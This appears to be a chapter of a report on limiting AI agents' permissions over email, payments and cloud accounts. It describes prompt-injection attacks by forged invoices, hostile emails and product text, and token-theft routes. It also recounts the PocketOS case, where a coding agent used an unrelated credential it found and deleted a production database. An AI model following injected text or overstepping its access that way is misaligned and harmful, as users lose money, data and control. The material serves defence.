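There is a case for not trying to verify intentions. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* accepts that a misled agent may choose badly and relies on signed limits to keep the worst financial and logical outcomes "strictly bounded". Such limits are simple enough for ordinary code to enforce without interpreting language.

The best experimental support comes from *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026), which tested five small open models on 128 tasks involving files, calendars, mail and payments, with hostile text in the material they read. Each time a model chose an action, the test system saved the request and submitted it unchanged under different kinds of authorization, so any difference in outcome came from the authorization and not from chance variation in the model.

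The models made 2,054 requests outside their tasks. With a broad token, 1,649 of them went through. These successful requests made up between 8.9% and 37.8% of a model's valid decisions after it read the hostile text, depending on the model. With a token limited to the task's own actions and resources, none went through, and the system refused no permitted request. Adding DPoP or a separate policy program prevented no further harm because the narrow token had already stopped every request outside the task.

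Hagverdiyev wrote the limits for every task by hand, so the zero result mainly confirms that correct limits work when a service enforces them. The experiment didn't test whether anyone can derive correct limits from an ordinary request. An agent that pays a forged invoice or buys the more expensive cartridge would also count as staying within its task if the limits allowed that payment.

Louck and colleagues measured how far AP2's own limits reach. They applied a payee list and an amount ceiling to 2,332 successful attacks on 27 models:

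| What the attack achieved | List of allowed payees | Ceiling at the requested price |
|---|---|---|
| Sent the money to another seller | Refused every case | – |
| Raised the price | – | Refused every case |
| Added an item without changing the total | – | Accepted every case |
| Promoted a dearer product | – | Refused every case |

When a generous budget replaced the tight ceiling, the more expensive products were accepted too. These two limits therefore stop much of the harm, as long as somebody sets them. AP2's sample agent for purchases with the user present leaves them empty, and the sample software treats an empty list as having no violations. The sample for unattended purchases fills them in.

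For an assistant that buys office supplies, this is probably good enough. If Ana's limits are tight and she wrote them herself, the worst result is an overpriced cartridge. PAuth or a confirmation rule would save her little money and might interrupt her several times a week.

The argument is weaker when the agent drafts the limits. The camera buyer's loss was also strictly bounded, but the merchant had suggested the figure. The argument is also weaker when the harm is not financial. The lookup attack happens before any mandate exists, so a mandate's limits don't apply to it, and a spending cap cannot limit the damage from a disclosed letter.

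A limit also caps only what each user can lose, not what an attacker can gain across many users. Suppose a merchant's product text reaches 10,000 shopping agents and steers half of them to a cartridge that costs 35 euros more. The merchant takes in an extra 175,000 euros without exceeding any user's limit. Each purchase would look normal to the customer's own wallet, but a marketplace or card network that handles thousands of these orders could detect that agents were choosing the more expensive cartridge far more often than people do.

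## What do email, payment and cloud accounts each require?

Spending limits suit purchases, but Ana's mail and servers need other controls. The controls each account needs depend mostly on the worst harm a single request could do and whether anyone could reverse it.

### Email: a disclosed message stays disclosed

The most harmful thing an agent can do with a single email request is send private mail to an outsider. Gmail lets a sender cancel a message for up to 30 seconds, which doesn't help a user who isn't watching, and nobody can take back a message the recipient has read. Deleting mail is usually less harmful because Gmail keeps deleted messages in the trash for 30 days. A program can bypass the trash only if it holds Google's broadest Gmail permission, which covers the whole mailbox.

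A mailbox also gives access to other accounts, because many services let people reset a forgotten password by email. Suppose a thief copies a token that can only read Ana's mail. The thief enters her address on her cloud company's "forgot password" page, reads the reset link through the token and chooses a new password. The thief then controls her servers, unless the cloud company also asks for a passkey after a reset.

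An assistant that reads email takes in text that anyone can write. Google's *Configure the Gmail MCP server* advises users not to have an AI application process emails from unverified sources. This advice is hard to follow when the assistant's job is to sort the inbox.

Simon Willison uses "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can see private data, reads untrusted text and can send information out. Ana's assistant does the first two when it reads her mail, so the practical defence is to withhold permission to send.

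### Permission to read, draft and send

Google and Microsoft divide these permissions differently:

| Permission | Read the mailbox | Write drafts | Send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail: `gmail.readonly` | Yes | No | No |
| Gmail: `gmail.compose` | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gmail: `gmail.send` | No | No | Yes |
| Gmail: `gmail.modify` | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft: `Mail.Read` | Yes | No | No |
| Microsoft: `Mail.ReadWrite` | Yes | Yes | No |
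| Microsoft: `Mail.Send` | No | No | Yes |

Gmail has no permission that allows drafting without sending. Google's setup instructions from August 2026 described a Gmail server for agents that could create drafts but not send them, yet the token it requested included `gmail.compose`, which allows both. A hostile email could not have made the agent send anything through that server, but a thief who copied the token could have sent mail through the regular Gmail API.

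Microsoft's permissions can let an assistant draft replies without letting it send them. The assistant still needs watching, because Microsoft's "ReadWrite" permission lets it read, create, update and delete email. If misled, it could add a recipient to a draft that Ana wrote, and she might send it without checking the recipients again.

Microsoft's permissions also differ greatly depending on who grants them. If Ana grants `Mail.Send`, the assistant can send as her. If an administrator grants it to an application that runs with no user signed in, the application can send as anyone in the organization unless an administrator restricts it to particular mailboxes.

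Splitting the work between two agents is safer. One reads and files mail but can't send it, while the other sends a message that Ana has approved and can't read the mailbox. The second agent should receive the finished message and the recipient's address as fixed data, because free text from the first agent could carry instructions from a hostile email. The Gmail permission suited to filing, `gmail.modify`, also allows sending, so a credential broker or a restricted list of tools has to enforce the split.

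Permission to change mail settings deserves the same caution as permission to send. Google's server requires an additional scope, `gmail.settings.basic`, before an agent can create a filter. A misled agent could create one that moves the bank's security alerts somewhere Ana never looks, and the filter would keep working after she revoked the agent's token.

### Google's new rules for agents

On 24 November 2026 Google announced that agents will have to reach Gmail, Drive and its other office services through its own MCP servers or its command-line program. Help Net Security's *Google mandates MCP or CLI access for Workspace AI agents* (2026) reports that Google will begin technical enforcement on 1 February 2027 and that conventional applications may keep using the older interfaces. Google's reason, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Requires AI Agents to Access Workspace Through Approved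 Methods*, is that the older interfaces suited applications "where a valid OAuth token implied user intent". If Google enforces the rule by refusing agents' tokens at the older interfaces, it will also close the gap in the August design.

Each agent must also have its own OAuth client, which the developer marks as belonging to an AI agent, so logs now show Ana's assistant separately from her other applications.

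Google's servers prompt the user for approval before sensitive actions. Mynavi News' *Google Workspace、AIエージェントの管理を強化 Gmail送信やファイル共有に事前承認* (2026) lists sending mail outside the organization, changing who can open a Drive file, and making bulk edits, and says that administrators' policies determine when the prompts appear. A user's approval can't override an administrator's block.

Google delivers these prompts through form elicitation. The server holds the request and returns a form to the agent's runtime, which shows it to Ana and sends back her answer. The model cannot skip the form, so this method protects against a hostile email. Hostile software that controls the runtime could fill in the form itself, but a passkey prompt on Ana's phone would prevent this.

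Under Google's instructions for service accounts, which can act for users across an organization, unattended programs may run only actions that need no interactive approval. For runtimes that can't display the approval form, Google provides a second address that offers only the tools and results that work without it under the default policy.

Google's Gmail MCP server can now send mail. Smith (2026), in *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers*, found on 26 November that the server's tools for sending, replying and forwarding required partner access. By early December, Google's instructions listed all three as available. Developers who relied on these tools being unavailable should now block them explicitly.

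Google plans to let administrators and users hide particular emails, files and folders from outside agents. Hiding password-reset messages would remove much of the danger of a read-only token. For agents that companies build inside Google's office services, administrators can allow access to all Google data, only specified scopes, or none. By default, these agents can request access to all of it.

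A short-lived token is adequate for reading and filing email, and tying it to a device-bound key would be better. The assistant needs Ana's approval for each message it sends to a new recipient. A signed limit that lists the permitted recipients can cover routine replies, but it doesn't stop the assistant from telling a permitted supplier something confidential. Overnight, the assistant should leave drafts instead of sending messages.

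### Payment: how fast the money leaves

A single request to a bank account can transfer the whole balance to a stranger. Instant euro payments reach the recipient within ten seconds, and the sender's bank generally can't take the money back without the recipient's cooperation. Card payments are easier to reverse because the cardholder can dispute a charge through the card network. An agent that buys things unattended should therefore pay by card where it can.

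Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the payee's name with the name on the receiving account and warn the payer of a mismatch before a transfer goes ahead. Ana's assistant can't make this check from an invoice. The warning would expose many forged invoices if a person saw it, but if the bank sends it only to the runtime, a misled agent may continue anyway. A bank that accepts unattended payments should therefore refuse the transfer when the names don't match.

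### Card tokens for one merchant and one amount

A card token is a substitute for a card number. The card network can match it to the card and restrict it to one shop or device. Unlike OAuth access tokens, most card tokens also need a new code for each payment.

The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and Stripe published in 2025, adds limits suited to agents. The buyer's software sends the payment processor the card details together with an allowance, and the processor returns a token subject to it. For Ana's invoice, the allowance could look like this:

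```json
{
  "reason": "one_time",
  "max_amount": 24000,
  "currency": "eur",
  "merchant_id": "supplier",
  "checkout_session_id": "order-88",
  "expires_at": "2026-12-05T18:00:00Z"
}
```

The amount is in cents, so the token allows one payment of up to 240 euros to this supplier for this order until 6 p.m. A thief who copied the token could not use it at another shop. A misled agent could not raise the amount after the processor issued the token, but it could request the wrong allowance beforehand.

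Visa and Mastercard announced programmes for agents in April 2025. In Visa Intelligent Commerce, the cardholder verifies her identity when she connects a card to an agent and sets instructions such as a spending limit. Visa issues a token for that agent and can compare each payment with her instructions before releasing the credentials. Mastercard's Agent Pay issues "agentic tokens" tied to a registered agent and to the permissions the cardholder gave it. The merchant and the issuing bank can see that an agent made the purchase, which they can't tell when an ordinary card number is typed into a form.

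Visa also published the Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025 to help shops distinguish approved shopping agents from other automated visitors. The agent's key signs its web requests using HTTP Message Signatures, with one label for browsing and another for paying. The signature identifies the agent, but evidence of what the cardholder wanted has to come from her instructions or from signed mandates such as those in AP2.

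### Who pays for an agent's mistake in the United States

In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its implementing rule, Regulation E, cover transfers from consumers' bank accounts, including debit-card payments. The rule treats a transfer as unauthorized if someone other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it. The consumer's maximum loss then depends on how quickly she reports it:

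| When she reports a lost or stolen card or code | Most she can lose |
|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning of it | $50 |
| Later than that | $500 |
| More than 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing the transfers | No limit on transfers made after the 60 days that faster notice would have prevented |

These limits probably protect Ana when a thief steals the assistant's token, but they may not when the assistant itself overspends. Under the official commentary on Regulation E, a consumer who gives her card and some authority to another person, such as a relative or co-worker, is fully liable if that person exceeds the authority, unless she has told the bank that the person's transfers are no longer authorized. If a court applied this rule to an agent that had permission to spend 100 dollars and spent 400, Ana would be liable for the full 400.

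The analogy may fail because Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organization, and an agent is neither. A court could instead treat the company that operates the agent as the person, or treat the agent as a tool and the payment as Ana's own. It is also unclear whether an OAuth token counts as an "access device", the regulation's term for a card, code or other means of access that a consumer can use to start a transfer.

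The bank doesn't know the limit Ana agreed with her relative, but a signed mandate would give it the limit in advance. If the bank received a mandate for 100 dollars and paid 400, Ana could argue that it had notice that the larger payment was unauthorized. That argument seems strong, but the question is open. The commentary on exceeded authority refers to notice that a person's transfers are "no longer authorized", which suggests that the customer must withdraw the authority completely.

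Transfers caused by prompt injection are even harder to classify. Under the commentary, a transfer is unauthorized if it is made by someone who obtained the consumer's card or code through fraud, but generally not if the consumer makes it herself because a fraudster lied to her. Neither rule clearly fits when a forged invoice misleads the assistant, because the fraudster never holds the credential and Ana never makes the decision.

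Credit cards fall under a different rule, Regulation Z, which caps the cardholder's liability for unauthorized use at 50 dollars. Use is unauthorized only if whoever used the card lacked actual, implied or apparent authority, so an agent that looked authorized to the merchant may count as authorized. Regulation E does not cover business accounts. If Ana pays her supplier from one, her contract with the bank and state commercial law mostly determine who is liable for an unauthorized payment.

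Whether she owes the merchant anything is a separate issue. Under a federal law on electronic signatures, a contract formed by software agents can be valid as long as their action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. If an agent bought something she never requested, she and the merchant would dispute whether the purchase was attributable to her.

### Who pays in Europe

Under the EU's current payment directive, a payment is authorized only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with her bank. Otherwise, the bank must normally refund her by the end of the next business day. She may have to bear up to 50 euros of the loss if somebody used a lost or stolen payment instrument. She bears the whole loss if she acted fraudulently, or broke her duties deliberately or through gross negligence.

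The bank must prove that it authenticated the payment and recorded it correctly, and a record of a valid credential isn't necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorized it. If the bank did not require strong customer authentication, the customer bears no loss from an unauthorized payment unless she acted fraudulently. A bank that lets agents pay without strong customer authentication therefore takes on much of the risk of theft.

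For an assistant with a 300-euro limit, the results would probably be as follows:

| What happens | Likely position under the directive |
|---|---|
| The bank pays 310 euros | Unauthorized, because Ana never consented to that amount |
| A thief uses a copied token | Unauthorized, so the bank refunds her unless she was grossly negligent |
| The assistant buys a 95-euro cartridge when she asked for a 60-euro one | Authorized, if she agreed that the limit itself gives consent |
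| A forged invoice leads the assistant to pay 240 euros to a fraudster | Disputed, because the payment fits the limit but Ana did not choose the payee |

In the last case, the directive's rule on account numbers may also hurt her, because a bank that sends the money to the account number in the order has generally executed it correctly, even if the account belongs to somebody else. But under the newer duty to check names, the bank can be liable if it skipped the check.

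It is also unclear what would count as gross negligence. Customers must take reasonable steps to keep their security credentials safe, so a bank could argue that Ana was grossly negligent if she pasted her banking password into the assistant's settings. That argument is weaker if she used a connection the bank offers to agents. In the US, by contrast, the commentary on Regulation E bars banks from increasing a consumer's liability because she was careless.

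The agent's classification also affects refunds. The directive gives payers eight weeks to reclaim some merchant-initiated payments if the authorization did not state the exact amount and the charge was higher than they could reasonably expect. Berryman reads the Council's position on the new regulation to mean that a purchase by an agent doesn't count as merchant-initiated. If so, Ana could not use that refund right. The company running the assistant might also need a licence to start payments from accounts at other banks, and would then fall under the rules on sharing losses.

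Because the law is unsettled, a bank has good reason to ask for evidence that distinguishes these cases. A passkey signature over the amount and payee suits a transfer to a new account, while a mandate with a low spending limit and a list of approved payees suits repeat purchases. A short-lived token is enough for reading balances. A device-bound key helps show that a disputed order did not come from a thief's computer.

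### Cloud: temporary roles in place of stored keys

In a cloud account, one request can delete a database, and another can create an administrator who keeps access after the agent stops. Both can be worse than a bad payment, because the harm from lost data has no fixed limit and an attacker with administrator rights can remove the owner's means of recovery.

The large cloud companies let a program get temporary permissions instead of storing a key. At Amazon Web Services (AWS), this works through a role, a named set of permissions that nobody holds permanently. A program that the role trusts asks to assume it and receives credentials that last from 15 minutes to 12 hours, usually one hour by default. The program can also ask for fewer permissions than the role allows. For example, Ana's assistant could assume a role that manages ten servers but receive credentials that only let it stop server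 17.

The program still has to prove that it may assume the role. If it used a stored key for this, a thief could steal that key. Workload identity federation removes the stored key when another system can vouch for the program. Suppose the assistant runs each night on a hosted platform:

1. The platform, which started the assistant's job, issues it a short signed token. The token names the platform, the customer, the job and the cloud company that should accept it.
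2. The job sends this token to the cloud company's credential service.
3. The service checks the signature against the platform's public key, then compares the names in the token with a rule that Ana set up beforehand.
4. If they match, the service returns temporary credentials for the role.
5. The job stops server 17, and the credentials expire.

An attacker who searches the assistant's code won't find a cloud key. The rule in step 3 has to be exact, because if it checked only that the token came from the platform, any other customer of that platform could take the role. Hostile software inside the job can also request credentials the same way, as the malicious code in Microsoft's Agent Framework tried to do.

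A laptop usually has no platform that can confirm its identity. Ana can sign in and give the assistant a session that ends after a few hours. For unattended work, AWS's Roles Anywhere service lets a machine use a certificate to get temporary credentials. The service's software can use a private key kept in a TPM, which binds the key to the device, but the temporary credentials can still be copied.

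Google Cloud gives each agent its own identity, without shared or long-lived keys, according to Help Net Security. Customers can require a second login check or human approval before an agent opens sensitive storage, changes permissions or modifies production systems. Google says cancelling an agent's identity ends its access immediately. AWS marks requests that arrive through its managed MCP servers, so a policy can let a user delete a server but refuse the same request from an agent. Requests that an agent sends directly to AWS don't carry the mark, so the agent should have no credentials other than those it uses with the MCP servers.

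### Stopping, deleting and recovering

Cloud companies generally have separate permissions for stopping and deleting a server, so Ana can let an agent stop servers without letting it delete them. Stopping is easier to reverse, but a stopped server may lose its public network address, and some also lose everything on their temporary disks. The agent's role should therefore cover only servers that Ana has labelled as safe to stop.

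For deletion, several services offer a recovery window, a period in which the owner can change her mind:

| What the agent deletes | Typical window |
|---|---|
| An encryption key at AWS | 7 to 30 days, 30 by default |
| A file in Google Cloud Storage | 7 days by default |
| A whole Google Cloud project | About 30 days |
| A secret in Azure Key Vault | 7 to 90 days |

A recovery window protects deleted data only if the agent can't shorten it. Azure, for instance, has a "purge protection" setting that prevents anyone from permanently removing a deleted secret before the window ends. An agent that is allowed to delete files should not have permission to change retention settings or delete backups. Copies in another account offer better protection, because the agent can't reach any credential that opens them. Neither recovery windows nor backups can undo a disclosure, such as an agent copying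 a customer database out of the account.

### PocketOS: one request, nine seconds

In April 2026, Jer Crane, founder of the car-rental software company PocketOS, described how a coding agent had deleted the company's production database. The agent, the code editor Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment at the hosting company Railway. It ran into a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume.

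The agent looked for a credential that could do this and found an API token in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses through Railway's command-line program, but Railway had not restricted it to that purpose. The agent sent one request, which took about nine seconds and deleted both the live data and its backups, because Railway stored a volume's backups in the same volume. Crane's most recent separate copy was about three months old. Railway later recovered the data and changed the interface so that such deletions no longer take effect immediately.

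No attacker was involved. The agent had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment, and its request passed every check Railway made. A token restricted to web addresses would have stopped the request, as would a broker that kept the token off the developer's machine or a rule requiring a person's signature before deletion. A short token lifetime would have helped only if the token had already expired. Railway recovered the data from its own disaster backups, which customers can't count on.

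This account comes from Crane, the customer who was harmed, and it doesn't show how often agents do such things. But the technical steps are simple, and Railway's change to its interface addressed one of them.

### Servers and keys that the agent creates

Resources that an agent creates with temporary credentials may remain after the credentials expire. Suppose an attacker misleads an assistant that holds a one-hour role with permission to create access keys. The assistant can create a permanent key that the attacker can use for months, so the role's short lifetime offers almost no protection.

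Cloud servers often have their own identity, which lets programs on them reach other services. If the assistant can launch a server with an administrator's identity and run commands on it, those commands run with administrator rights, even though the assistant's own permissions never included those rights.

To limit this route, AWS requires separate permission to attach a role to a server, and Google Cloud requires permission to use the identity being attached. AWS also lets an organization set a fixed limit on the permissions of any role a program creates. Microsoft warns of a similar risk in identity systems, where an application that can manage other applications' credentials can act as those applications, and one that can assign permissions can give itself more. An agent that cleans up servers needs neither of these permissions.

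Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, argue that checking the request is not enough. In their example, a task is allowed to spend 20 dollars on one isolated, read-only machine. The order, price and receipt are all correct, but the provider returns a machine with an administrator credential. Spending limits also don't cover free resources. An agent could use four aliases to enrol four free workers when its user meant to allow one. If the agent buys a credential and gets a refund, the money returns to the budget, but the credential still works.

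Their design puts a new resource in quarantine before the agent can use it:

1. The agent proposes the acquisition, and the system reserves any money it needs.
2. A broker sends the request to the provider and stores whatever comes back. The agent doesn't receive it.
3. Software reads the provider's authenticated records to find out what the resource can actually do.
4. The broker checks this against the task's limits, counting everything the agent and its helpers already hold.
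5. If the total is acceptable, the agent gets a handle that works only through the broker, and the broker checks each later use.

The fourth step can enforce a rule such as "this agent may read customer data or publish to the web, but not both". Checking each resource separately would miss the forbidden combination.

In tests, the design accepted all 20 safe sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. Zhu and Wang also connected it to Docker, a program that runs software in isolated containers. Both safe cases finished, and none of the 16 unsafe ones led to an unauthorized request to start a container. Zhu and Wang devised these small test sets themselves. Their proofs assume that every new resource passes through the broker, and that the provider's records are authentic and complete enough to show what the resource can do. An agent with a spare credential, like the one at PocketOS, would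 bypass the broker.

Few companies are likely to build all of this soon, but a simpler rule would address most of the danger. An agent's role should not let it create keys, identities or permissions, and any server the agent creates should have no identity unless a person approves one.

### Ana's three tasks

| Task | Ana is present | Nobody is present |
|---|---|---|
| Sort the mail | A short-lived token for reading and filing, tied to a device-bound key where the provider supports it. The assistant writes drafts and Ana sends them. | The same token, with the sending, forwarding and filter tools switched off. Drafts wait until morning, and password-reset messages stay hidden if the provider allows it. |
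| Pay the 240-euro invoice | Ana's passkey signature on her phone over the amount and the account number, after the bank has checked the payee's name. | A mandate that she signed earlier, with a low ceiling and the supplier's known account. A new account number or a name mismatch waits for her. |
| Stop the idle server | A temporary role that can stop servers with the right label. Ana confirms that this one is not a spare. | The same role through workload identity federation or a device-bound key, only for servers that she labelled beforehand. The role cannot delete anything, change backups or create keys, and the cloud company notifies her. |
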